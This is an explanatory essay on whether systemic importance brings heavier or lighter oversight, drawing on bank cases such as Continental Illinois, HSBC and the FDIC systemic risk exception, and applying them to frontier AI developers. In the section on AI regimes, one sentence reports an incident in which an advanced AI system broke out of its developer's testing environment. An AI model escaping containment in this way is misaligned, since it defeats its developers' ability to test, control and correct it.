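# Whether systemic importance brings heavier or lighter oversight of AI developers

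## What it means for a bank or an AI developer to be systemically important

A firm is systemically important if its failure or malfunction would do serious harm well beyond its owners, creditors and customers. Bank regulators developed the idea, and legal scholars and AI researchers have since applied it to technology companies, including frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The label's effect on a firm is less clear, because governments have rescued large banks on terms that small banks could not get but have also put large banks under rules that small banks escape. A prediction that AI developers will be treated like banks therefore needs to specify which precedent it means, since the rescues point to lighter oversight and the rules to heavier.

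### Continental Illinois

A bank runs mostly on borrowed money. At the end of 1983, Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and the seventh largest in the United States, had $40.7 billion of assets, mostly loans, and owed $38.8 billion, mostly to depositors. The remaining $1.8 billion was the bank's capital, which belonged to its shareholders. Capital takes the first losses, so depositors and other lenders lose money only when losses on loans exceed it. Continental's capital was 4.5 percent of its assets, by the figures in the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, and other large American banks of the period had similar ratios.

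The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks, in 1984 up to $100,000 each. Small savers therefore have no reason to hurry to withdraw their money when a bank looks shaky. Large depositors do, because the law deliberately leaves their money above the limit uninsured, on the theory that they can judge a bank's risks and will leave a reckless one. Continental had few small savers because Illinois law forbade banks to open branches. It borrowed from companies, other banks and foreign money markets, and insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of its liabilities, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

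Continental's trouble grew out of fast lending. It nearly tripled its domestic business loans between 1976 and 1981, and it bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans, equal to more than half its capital, from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. By early 1984 it had $2.3 billion of loans that borrowers were not paying as agreed, more than its entire capital. A bank usually recovers something on such loans, but Continental's lenders could see that the losses might still exhaust its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Uninsured Deposits as a Source of Market Discipline* recounts how they had already run once, after Penn Square failed. They ran again around May 7, 1984, and Continental lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

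A $4.5 billion loan package from sixteen other banks did not stop the run. On May 17 the authorities announced $2 billion of new funds. The Federal Reserve promised to meet any need for cash, and the FDIC guaranteed all depositors and general creditors, even for amounts above the $100,000 limit. The authorities looked for a buyer for two months but found none. In July the FDIC took on $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital and took 80 percent of the parent company. The top managers and the board lost their jobs and the shareholders lost practically everything, so the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the episode as a bailout of the bank's creditors. The FDIC put its loss at about $1.1 billion.

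At a congressional hearing that autumn, C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency and so the chief supervisor of national banks, admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest ones. Representative Stewart McKinney replied that the country had "a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." He was probably not the first to use the phrase, as Marketplace (2023) points out, but the hearing made it famous. It now refers to the expectation that the state will not let a firm collapse because the collapse would do others too much harm. Critics objected that banks that count on a rescue have reason to take more risk, which economists call moral hazard, and can borrow more cheaply than banks without a safety net. A House study reached the same conclusion about borrowing within a year, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

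Closing Continental could have hurt the almost 2,300 banks that had funds there. The FDIC counted 66 that had more than their entire capital at Continental, and another 113 with between half and all of it. House staff objected that the count exaggerated the danger because it ignored both the insured $100,000 and whatever Continental's assets would have fetched. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, answered that nobody had predicted 66 failures, but that the small banks would probably have lost more than $1 billion, some would have failed, and a liquidation would have tied up their money for a long time. Rumours can also spread doubt from one bank to another. A week after the rescue, shares in Manufacturers Hanover, another large bank, fell 11 percent in a day on rumours of funding problems. It is still unclear how far the damage from closing Continental would have spread. Federal Reserve History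 describes the evidence from other banks' share prices as mixed and generally weak.

The case that systemic importance instead brings banks heavier oversight rests on reforms made after the 2008 crisis. The G20 governments endorsed a combination of more loss-absorbing funds, closer supervision and new procedures for winding banks down, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2021), which coordinates national regulators. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed systemically important firms under heightened regulation and required large banks to write living wills, which are plans for their own orderly closure.

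### Three counts of oversight

Oversight can be heavier or lighter in the rules authorities set beforehand, in how they respond when trouble appears, and in how they treat a firm that fails. Continental shows that we can predict little about oversight at one of these stages from oversight at another.

Before then, the bank's size had not led regulators to place special restraints on it. House staff later faulted the Comptroller's office for taking no decisive action before 1983 to slow the bank's growth or raise its capital. They also faulted the Federal Reserve for approving the parent company's expansion while Fed examiners were criticising the bank's capital and funding. Charles Partee, a Federal Reserve governor, explained that when a bank can show good profits from new business, an attempt to hold it back is "just not going to be acceptable."

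Supervisors hesitated after Penn Square exposed the problem. According to the journalist William Greider, whose account the FDIC relays, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker urged Continental's directors in 1982 to change both management and lending policy. The directors refused and warned that the regulators would take the blame if the bank failed. No formal order followed. This is forbearance, which means that an authority chooses not to enforce a rule, or to delay enforcing it, against a firm that has breached it or is in trouble. The forbearance was limited, because in 1983 the Comptroller's office bound Continental to a formal agreement on its lending and funding. It may also have made little difference, since the Federal Reserve's general counsel thought the damage was done by the time Penn Square failed.

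When Continental failed, its creditors were paid in full, while its owners and managers were hit about as hard as they would have been in a closure. The FDIC's historians consider "too big to liquidate" a more accurate phrase than "too big to fail." Large depositors at small banks fared worse than Continental's. In 1983 and 1984 the FDIC wound up 13 banks by a method that paid these depositors only part of what they were owed, but the Continental rescue effectively ended that experiment.

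A very large American bank today faces much stricter rules before it gets into trouble than Continental did, but the law still allows authorities to protect uninsured depositors to preserve financial stability, as they did in 2023.

### Frontier models and training compute

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running text and other data through the function and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve the outputs. A frontier model is one whose abilities are at or near the highest level yet reached. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a similar legal term, "high-impact capabilities", as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

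Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers often start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which they cannot do for most test results. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model whose training compute passes a set level is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and enters the Act's systemic-risk tier.

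Like a bank's total assets, training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. It doesn't indicate how many hospitals or ministries rely on the model, or whether its developer can pay its debts.

### Harm from failure and harm from operation

Under the standard definition, given in the FSB's *Ending Too-Big-To-Fail*, a bank is systemically important if its size, complexity and connections mean that its distress or disorderly failure would significantly disrupt the financial system and the economy.

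An AI developer could be systemically important because, if it failed, businesses that build on its models would lose a service they could not quickly replace, and its lenders and investors would lose money. *Systemically Important Technology*, by Kevin Werbach and David Zaring, argues that some technology platforms have become so interconnected and essential that their failure could be catastrophic. Size is only one factor. A city's electricity distributor may be a modest company, but its failure would disrupt the whole city. Werbach and Zaring propose a new legal category for such firms, and a 2022 Oxford Law Blogs post, also titled *Systemically Important Technology*, lists dominant cloud providers among the candidates.

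A developer can also do widespread harm while it is solvent and its model is running as built. Jones and Samples (2022), in *On the Systemic Importance of Digital Platforms*, set aside whether social media and similar services are too big to fail and asked whether the harm these services do in the ordinary course of business, from election interference to damage to mental health, justifies heightened oversight. West (2026) similarly testified to the US Senate that AI companies could do damage whether or not the "AI bubble" bursts, and especially if everything goes as the industry intends.

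The two kinds of harm call for different tools. Extra capital makes a bank less likely to fail, but a developer with plenty of cash can still release a model that helps criminals break into computer networks. Testing the model might catch that problem, but it wouldn't help customers stranded by a bankruptcy. A lenient government would rescue an insolvent company, but would leave rules unwritten or unenforced when the danger is a healthy company's product.

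Bank law is broader than its usual definition of systemic importance suggests. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US regulators, can place financial companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. The U.S. Code's *Council authority* provisions and the section that follows them allow this if a company's "material financial distress" could threaten financial stability, or if the nature, scale or mix of its activities could. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) treats these as two separate standards, either of which is enough. The activities must still threaten the financial system, so an elevated risk of cyberattack or of a pandemic would not count by itself.

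Most of the other bank regimes, including capital surcharges, resolution plans and the systemic risk exception, address only failure. The systemic risk exception is the clause that lets US authorities set aside the cheapest way of resolving a failed bank.

AI regimes, by contrast, focus mostly on harm from the models rather than harm from a developer's failure. In the EU AI Act, systemic risk arises from a model's high-impact capabilities and takes effect through its reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The examples in the Act's *Recital 110* include major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, and the conditions that influence the risk include misuse and the model's autonomy. "Reach" is close to dependence, but the definition doesn't include a developer's insolvency. In the United States, two rival House bills of July 2026, one called the FRONTIER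 Act, would create emergency powers over the leading developers. MINT Lab (2026) reports that sponsors of both bills cited the same incident, in which an advanced system, in one cosponsor's words, "broke out of its own developer's testing environment." State laws on frontier models also address catastrophic harm from the models, regardless of the developer's finances.

### Both readings applied to AI companies

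In *Is AI too big to fail?*, published in The Fulcrum, law professor Kevin Frazier treats the rescue of Continental as a warning, though he doesn't name the bank. He thinks the government would find the collapse of OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia or a handful of other companies unacceptable. If one of them "took a financial tumble", or if its models proved badly flawed, he expects that the public would have to save the risk takers. These are different problems, because public money can keep an insolvent company open but does not repair a flawed model. Of Frazier's remedies, tougher testing before release addresses the flaws, while more competition and non-digital backups for public services reduce dependence. He doesn't mention that Continental's shareholders and managers were not saved.

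Rescue could also mean public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for running the developers' operations somewhat like water or electricity utilities if they fail financially. Critics also called the FDIC's 80 percent stake in Continental a nationalisation, though the bank ended up in private hands and Bank of America bought it in 1994.

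The post-2008 rules are the model for Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Mehta proposes a class of Systemically Important AI Institutions, laboratories whose "failure or compromise" would have serious consequences across the AI sector, and would hold them to stricter requirements. The phrase covers both kinds of harm. The main measure of risk is narrower:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

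Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. A higher score requires larger "buffers", which are safeguards such as network isolation, independent audits and slower deployment, rather than the capital a bank would hold. A powerful model isolated from the outside world would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for reach in the most capable models. The formula does not include cash or debt, so a laboratory close to bankruptcy would get the same score as a rich one running the same model in the same way.

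## Why authorities spare large firms, and how strict rules try to stop them

The same problem can lead a government both to rescue banks and to adopt strict rules for them. An authority wants banks to believe that it will close them if they get into trouble, because bankers who believe this will be more careful. But once a large bank is in trouble, closing it would hurt so many other people that the authority prefers to wait. Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent, because the planner will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes.

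### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A supervisor learns that a large bank is in trouble. Closing it now would cost the public $10 billion. If the supervisor waits, the bank may recover at no cost to anyone, but it has a 40 percent chance of collapsing later and costing the public $20 billion. The expected cost of waiting is 40 percent of $20 billion, or $8 billion, so the supervisor leaves the bank open.

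A small bank gets into the same kind of trouble. Closing it would cost $1 billion, while waiting carries a 40 percent chance of a $4 billion loss, an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so the supervisor closes it. The supervisor applied the same test to both banks, and the odds were the same. The large bank got lighter treatment because closing it would cost ten times as much as closing the small one, but its later collapse would cost only five times as much. Size alone would not have been enough, because if the large bank's collapse would have cost $30 billion, the expected cost of waiting would have been $12 billion, and the supervisor would have closed it too.

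However, bankers who expect the supervisor to wait have less reason to avoid trouble. Suppose a large bank has a 5 percent chance of getting into trouble in any year if its managers expect the supervisor to close it in response, and a 15 percent chance if they expect the supervisor to wait. Always closing the bank would then cost the public an average of 5 percent of $10 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. Always waiting would cost 15 percent of $8 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. Closing is the cheaper policy over time, but once the bank is in trouble, the supervisor can save $2 billion by waiting. The managers know this, so a promise alone won't convince them that the supervisor will be strict.

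Now suppose the government makes the large bank prepare for its own closure while it is still healthy, which cuts the cost of closing it from $10 billion to $5 billion. Waiting still has an expected cost of $8 billion, so the supervisor closes the bank, and the managers have a reason to be careful. The small bank needs no such rule, because the supervisor would have closed it anyway. Strict rules for systemic firms are therefore partly a remedy for forbearance. Predictions of leniency and of special rules for the largest AI developers could both be right, because the leniency could be the reason for the rules.

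Extra capital instead makes trouble rarer, which is a large benefit, but it can also lower the expected cost of waiting. If more capital cut the chance of a later collapse from 40 to 20 percent, the expected cost of waiting would be only $4 billion, and the supervisor would again spare a bank that costs $5 billion to close. The public might be better off, but the threat of closure would be no more believable than before.

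### Three models of a broken promise

*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) models a bank that chooses its risks knowing which response will later cost the regulator least. *Economics of Banking* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Copenhagen, gives a simple version of the model. In each of two rounds, a bank invests one dollar of deposits. A safe investment earns a small but certain return, r. A risky one earns a larger return, ρ, with probability p, and otherwise loses everything. The risky investment is worse on average, but the bank keeps the gains while the regulator covers depositors' losses. After seeing the first investment, the regulator either closes the bank, at a cost C, or leaves it open for the second round.

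If the bank would gamble again in the second round, the regulator closes it after a first gamble only when

C < (1 − p)(1 − 2pρ) / p²

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safe investment earns 5 percent and the risky one earns 20 percent with a probability of 65 percent. The limit is then about 61 cents per dollar. Closing costs just below and just above it lead to opposite results:

| Cost of closing | Regulator's expected cost if it closes a bank that gambled | Regulator's expected cost if it leaves that bank open | Bank's first investment |
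|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 90 cents | 93 cents | Safe |
| 70 cents | $1.05 | $1.01 | Risky |

The bank's expected gains explain the last column. Gambling twice is worth 16.9 cents to the bank, playing safe and then gambling is worth about 16.3 cents, and gambling once and then being closed is worth only 13 cents. When closing costs 55 cents, the bank expects the regulator to close it if it gambles, so it plays safe in the first round. When closing costs 70 cents, the bank knows that the regulator will back down, so it gambles twice. If the regulator could commit to closing a bank that gambles even at 70 cents, the bank would play safe first and the regulator would not have to follow through. The regulator's expected cost would fall from $1.01 to 58 cents.

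Closing a bank can also be expensive because many others are failing at the same time. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, modelled two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. If one fails, the other can buy it, and the public loses little because bankers are better than outside investors at managing loans. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them, so the regulator must sell them to outsiders or rescue them. Rescue is cheaper if the outsiders would manage the loans badly enough. Banks that foresee a rescue lend to the same industry so that neither would fail alone.

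The regulator could discourage such herding by taking a large share of any bank it rescues, as the FDIC did with Continental. In the model, however, owners left with too small a stake choose bad projects that benefit them privately, which limits how much the regulator can take without damaging the bank.

Firms that are too small to be systemic alone can become systemic as a group. A small bank can't afford to buy a failed large one, so the large bank can expect a rescue whether or not the small one has also failed. The small bank gets a rescue only if the large one fails at the same time, which gives it a reason to copy the large bank's lending. As evidence, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American loans to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones.

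Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, extended the argument to help that reaches many banks at once, such as a cut in interest rates. The banks in their model fund long-term assets with short-term borrowing, which is profitable but leaves them exposed if lenders withdraw. Farhi and Tirole explained in an earlier version that a rate cut does largely the same damage elsewhere in the economy however many banks need it, while its benefit grows with the amount the banks have borrowed. Rescuing one bank would not justify the cut, but the authorities have little choice if every bank has borrowed this way, so each bank gains by doing the same. As a remedy, Farhi and Tirole derived a strict rule, set beforehand, that requires banks to hold a minimum of liquid assets and supervisors to monitor the quality of those assets.

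### Why the strict rules can fail too

An authority that makes strict rules may be tempted to relax them when it has to enforce them. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, a preliminary draft by Kahn and Santos (2015), models this problem for limits on bank borrowing. In the model, a bankruptcy costs society a fixed amount, and the regulator covers any shortfall smaller than that. If a bank owes $103 billion, has assets of $100 billion and its bankruptcy would cost society $10 billion, the regulator pays the missing $3 billion. Owners who expect this will borrow more. As the cost of bankruptcy rises without limit, the bank approaches 100 percent debt financing.

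A cap on borrowing would help, but the regulator also wants banks to issue some short-term debt because it gives the economy liquidity. A strict cap announced early encourages bank owners to work harder to make the bank sound. Once they have done that work, or failed to, the cap can no longer affect it, so the regulator would prefer a looser one. Owners who expect the looser cap work less hard, and rescues become more likely and more expensive.

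Kahn and Santos see a similar cycle in practice. Legislators forbid some kind of leniency, regulators improvise a workaround in the next crisis, and legislators then ban the workaround. For example, Congress imposed standards for "prompt corrective action" to make it harder for supervisors to ignore a bank's decline. It also made the Federal Reserve give up the interest on certain loans to banks that later failed.

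The cycle suggests that forbidding leniency has a different effect from making discipline cheaper. In the worked example, a ban on waiting would leave the cost of closure at $10 billion, so the supervisor would still have a reason to look for an exception. Cutting the cost to $5 billion would remove that reason. US law has tried both approaches. It limits leniency by requiring failed banks to be resolved in the least costly way, and it requires living wills, which are meant to make closure cheaper.

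### Delayed closures in 21 countries

The models predict delay, but a supervisor may also leave a weak bank open because it expects a recovery. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, therefore looked for a pattern that a bank's own condition could not explain. They followed the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000, excluding years when a bank was state-owned. Of 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other financial institutions acquired 32. Governments kept 34 of those 40 banks running under their own control.

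Many of these interventions probably came late. The banks that governments took over or closed had average capital of 4.4 percent of assets, against 9.3 percent for the survivors, and their average income was negative. Brown and Dinç reasoned that unless these banks had all made very large losses in the final year, they must have been losing money for several years before governments acted.

The main test estimated how the rate at which governments took over or closed a bank varied with the health of the country's other banks. It held the bank's own size, capital and income constant and allowed for the possibility that another bank would buy it first. As the other banks' health rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate rose by about 15 to 40 percent. Governments were therefore slower to act when more of the banking system was weak. A bad economy can't easily explain this result,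 because it would weaken other banks and increase failures at the same time, which is the opposite pattern.

The effect was stronger for larger banks, for weaker banks and for governments with larger budget deficits. The result for deficits fits the worked example, since closing a bank immediately is especially expensive for a government short of money. It also fits the less flattering explanation that politicians push costs into the future. Governments in the sample were less likely to act in the second half of an electoral cycle.

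The evidence is mixed on whether size itself protected banks. The three largest banks in each country were less likely to face takeover or closure, but the basic comparison found no effect of size. Brown and Dinç did not conclude either way whether a too-big-to-fail policy existed. Their sample contained only the largest banks in each country, so they could not compare very large banks with small ones. They also had no reliable data on milder steps, such as lending money to a weak bank or restricting its business while leaving it open.

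### HSBC and the decision not to prosecute

Authorities can also be lenient with a bank that is in no danger of failing. In December 2012, London-based HSBC admitted to breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions. At least $881 million of drug traffickers' money had passed through its US subsidiary, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. The bank had put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk and failed to monitor $670 billion of wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate. Elsewhere in the group, staff had removed the names of sanctioned countries from payment messages.

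Prosecutors charged HSBC with four felonies but agreed to a five-year deferred prosecution, under which the bank would avoid trial if it kept to the terms. HSBC gave up $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. It also accepted an outside monitor, replaced almost all of its senior management and took back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers. Neither the bank nor any of its employees stood trial for the violations.

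Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them." He feared that criminal charges could damage the national or even the world economy. He disavowed the testimony two months later. By then the House Financial Services Committee had opened an inquiry, but it needed subpoenas and about three years to obtain internal Treasury records. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff, concluded from those records that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, and that Holder and other senior officials had overruled it because they feared serious consequences for the financial system.

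British officials had warned of the same danger. OCCRP's *United States* (2016), drawing on the staff report, recounted that George Osborne, then the British finance minister, wrote to the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and that officials in London warned of "financial calamity". It is less clear that anyone had measured the danger. A Treasury official testified that prosecutors had asked for an assessment of the likely impact and that the Treasury had been unable to give a meaningful one.

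The staff report came from one party's investigation of the other party's administration, and the committee did not formally adopt it, but its central finding matches Holder's first testimony. The case is good evidence that HSBC's size affected the decision about whether to prosecute. It is weaker evidence that a small bank would have been treated more harshly, since nobody compared HSBC with a small bank that had done the same things. The U.S. Department of Justice described the penalty as the largest in any prosecution under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main U.S. law against money laundering.

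For AI developers, HSBC may be a closer precedent than Continental, because HSBC was solvent and the harm came from its business. Prosecutors feared the effects of criminal charges, and preparing the bank for bankruptcy would not have directly addressed that fear. They limited the damage from punishing the bank by choosing penalties that let it keep operating.

### Forbearance without capture

Critics often attribute leniency to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry rather than the public. This can happen when officials hope for jobs in the industry or rely on it for information and political support. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of this theory in 1971.

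The supervisor in the worked example spares the large bank because that minimises the expected cost to the public on that day, not because of capture. A more independent official would make the same decision. A captured supervisor would spare the bank even after the cost of closing it had fallen to $5 billion, and might spare a well-connected small bank too. Limits on lobbying or on officials' later careers might reduce capture, but they would not make a large bank cheaper to close. Capture can also produce heavier rules, if large firms want requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Critics have accused AI companies of seeking such requirements.

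Officials can also delay for selfish reasons unrelated to the industry's influence. *Role of relative performance in bank closure decisions*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, distinguishes time-inconsistency from misconduct by regulators and from a conflict of interest between the regulator and the taxpayer. Possible selfish motives include hiding poor supervision or past mistakes and, for elected officials, fear of losing office if too many banks appear to need help (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022).

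These explanations are hard to separate in practice. The electoral pattern that Brown and Dinç found points to politics, but their result for weak banking systems fits both political delay and a sincere attempt to limit damage. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that short-sighted officials may also rescue banks when rescue isn't the cheapest option at the time, and this is more likely when many banks have failed. Kahn and Santos accept that regulators' interests differ from the public's, but they regard time-inconsistency as the more fundamental problem because it would remain even if those interests were the same.

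### When delay is the cheaper course

Leniency can be the better policy, even in the long run. A supervisor who waits can still close the bank later, while a closure is hard to undo. In the worked example, strictness was better only because the expectation of leniency raised the yearly chance of trouble from 5 to 15 percent. If it had raised the chance only to 6 percent, always waiting would have cost $0.48 billion a year, slightly less than the $0.5 billion for always closing. Much of the disagreement about leniency is therefore about how strongly firms respond to it.

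Acharya and Yorulmazer cite suggestive evidence from research on American savings and loan associations, lenders that specialise in home mortgages. The larger ones, which had a better chance of rescue, invested more heavily in non-traditional activities. They might have done so anyway, though, because they had more staff and expertise.

How strict a regulator should be also depends on the odds of disaster. In the model of *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, the best policy is to wait if borrowers' collateral is unlikely enough to collapse in value, and to close problem banks promptly if a collapse is likely. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model can favour strictness when failure is unlikely, because the threat of liquidation changes how banks lend and the regulator will rarely have to carry it out.

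A regulator also needs to know enough to tell a bank that will recover from one that won't. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* accepts that a supervisor who acts too quickly could cause an avoidable collapse, and that occasional forbearance can be useful in sophisticated regulatory systems. But it recommends giving supervisors in developing countries less freedom to delay action, partly because they have worse information and because officials' interests are more likely to diverge from the public's. The argument about information could apply equally to a rich country's government that is new to overseeing AI developers and depends on them for most of what it knows about their models.

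## The systemic risk exception in US bank failure law, 1991 to 2023

In 1991, Congress tried to stop regulators from keeping failing banks open. Regulators had often waited to act during the banking crisis of the 1980s, and in many cases the delay increased losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC had also propped up some troubled banks with money or guarantees, a practice called open bank assistance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA) created two rules. Prompt corrective action requires supervisors to step in as a bank's capital falls, and least-cost resolution requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund. Congress attached the systemic risk exception to the least-cost rule.

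### The two rules of 1991

Under prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories, mainly by capital. A bank that falls below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth and dividends. The restrictions tighten as capital shrinks. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put it into receivership, in which the FDIC takes control and sells or winds up the bank.

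This rule works only if reported capital falls before the bank runs out of cash. In 2008, Wachovia and Citigroup reported that they were well capitalised while regulators expected them to run short of cash soon, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. After the 2023 bank failures, GAO called for additional triggers that would force supervisors to act earlier.

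These numbers, again invented, illustrate the least-cost rule. A failed bank owes $12 billion to insured depositors and $8 billion to uninsured ones, and its assets will fetch $18 billion, or 90 cents for each dollar of deposits. The FDIC pays the insured depositors in full and takes over their claim on the assets. It gets back $10.8 billion and loses $1.2 billion, while the uninsured depositors lose $0.8 billion. Paying everyone in full would raise the FDIC's loss to $2 billion, so the rule forbids it.

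Now suppose another bank offers to take over all the deposits and assets if the FDIC adds $1 billion. The buyer will accept less than the $2 billion shortfall because it wants the customers. This sale costs the fund less than the $1.2 billion, so the FDIC must choose it, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. According to GAO, the FDIC's most common method is a sale in which a buyer takes some or all of the deposits. The rule therefore allows uninsured depositors to be repaid in full, as long as the FDIC doesn't spend extra to protect them.

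The calculation counts only harm to the fund. The exception exists because, if the $0.8 billion loss set off runs at other banks, those runs could cost far more than the fund had saved. Even with the exception, FDICIA gave the FDIC less discretion than it had before 1991, when cost was only one of several goals the agency weighed.

### How the authorities invoke the exception

The exception requires a finding that the least-cost method threatens "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and that the proposed action could avoid or reduce those effects. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception in writing, by a vote of at least two-thirds of their members. When both boards are full, that means four of the FDIC's five members and five of the Federal Reserve's seven. The Treasury Secretary then makes the decision, called a determination,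 after consulting the President.

The Secretary must document the reasons and notify the relevant committees of Congress within three days, and GAO must review the decision. The FDIC must recover any resulting loss through a special assessment, a one-off charge on the banking industry. Since 2009 it has also been able to charge banks' parent companies.

GAO's two reviews do not record a case in which either board voted against using the exception, although the number of approvals required should make it hard to use. Both boards approved all five proposals they considered in 2008 and 2009, and both were unanimous in 2023. This isn't strong evidence that the votes are a formality, because officials from the three agencies talk beforehand and would be unlikely to hold a vote they expected to lose. The approval requirement may therefore block some proposals before any vote, where outsiders can't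 observe it.

### Wachovia to Bank of America, 2008 and 2009

GAO counted three determinations in 2008 and 2009. The Congressional Research Service counts five uses of the exception in the same period because it includes two plans that the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards recommended but on which Treasury had not made a determination at the time of GAO's review.

| Plan | Determination | What the guarantee covered | Outcome |
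|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | September 2008 | Losses above $42 billion on $312 billion of assets | Never took effect |
| New bank debt | October 2008 | More than $600 billion of borrowing | Completed at a profit |
| Payment accounts | October 2008 | Balances above the insurance limit in accounts that paid no interest | Completed at a loss |
| Citigroup | January 2009 | Most losses above $39.5 billion on about $300 billion of assets | Ended in December 2009 without a payout |
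| Bank of America | None | Part of the losses on $118 billion of assets | Never finalised |
| Legacy loans | None | Borrowing by investors who bought banks' troubled loans | Never went beyond a pilot |

Wachovia, the fourth-largest US banking company, had lost more than $9 billion in the first half of 2008, partly on mortgages. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve projected that a least-cost resolution would cost the insurance fund nothing, but they still recommended the exception because the losses would have fallen on Wachovia's bondholders and foreign depositors. Four days earlier, the FDIC had resolved Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, by the least-cost method, and its bondholders had lost heavily. Those losses made regulators more afraid that imposing losses on Wachovia's creditors would drive lenders away from other banks.

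Under the plan, Citigroup would have bought Wachovia's banking business for $2.2 billion and absorbed the first $42 billion of losses on the guaranteed assets. The FDIC would have covered the rest, in theory up to $270 billion, in return for $12 billion of preferred stock and warrants. A few days later, Wells Fargo agreed to buy all of Wachovia without FDIC help. The announcement of the Citigroup plan may still have mattered, since it helped Wachovia open for business on the Monday.

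The October determination went further because it helped the whole industry. Under the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program, the FDIC guaranteed new borrowing by banks and their parent companies, as well as large balances in the accounts that businesses use for payroll and bills. Banks paid fees for both guarantees. Over 90 percent of depository institutions with more than $10 billion in assets took part in each half of the program. Some market observers estimated that the debt guarantee cut the interest rate on certain debt by more than 1.4 percentage points.

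By the end of 2009, the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges and faced $6.6 billion in claims. All but $2 million of the claims came from the guarantee on payment accounts, mainly because many small banks failed. The debt guarantee mostly served large institutions, since small banks rely on deposits and issue little debt.

GAO found some support for the agencies' view that their use of the exception was legal, but it also raised doubts. The exception was part of a rule about failing banks, but the agencies had used it to help healthy banks and parent companies that the FDIC had never assisted before.

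Citigroup, the third-largest US bank, received the largest package. Its share price fell from over $14 to $3.77 during November 2008, and regulators doubted that it could survive the withdrawals they expected. The authorities announced help on November 23, although Treasury did not sign the determination until January. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses on the guaranteed assets and 10 percent of any further losses. Treasury would pay up to $5 billion of the rest and the FDIC up to $10 billion. They would have reached those limits at total losses of about $56 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York promised a loan if losses went beyond that point.

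The government also put $20 billion of capital into Citigroup, on top of $25 billion in October, and restricted its dividends and executive pay. Citigroup gave the FDIC and Treasury about $7 billion of preferred stock in return for the guarantee. By September 2009 it had recorded $5.3 billion of losses on the guaranteed assets, far below the level at which the government would have had to pay.

Regulators in 2008 worried that Citigroup's failure would make lenders lose confidence in other large banks and would disrupt payments and derivatives trading. They worried less about Citigroup's direct links to other banks, which don't seem to have been the main danger. The Federal Reserve estimated that the most exposed banking organisation would lose about 2.6 percent of its core capital if Citigroup failed. In the case of Continental Illinois, by contrast, officials had counted dozens of small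 banks with more than their whole capital at stake.

Bank of America got some of the benefit of a guarantee that never took effect. The authorities announced the plan on January 16, 2009, and the bank asked to withdraw in May. It agreed to pay $425 million, partly because the announcement had raised confidence in it. Treasury had made no determination, so the requirements to document the decision and notify Congress did not apply. GAO objected that an announcement could reassure markets and encourage risk-taking much as a formal decision would, but with less accountability.

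### Dodd-Frank closes the route to open banks

None of the banks in these cases was in FDIC receivership. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made receivership a condition, so the FDIC can now use the exception only to wind up a bank that has failed. Congress moved debt guarantees for the whole industry to a separate procedure.

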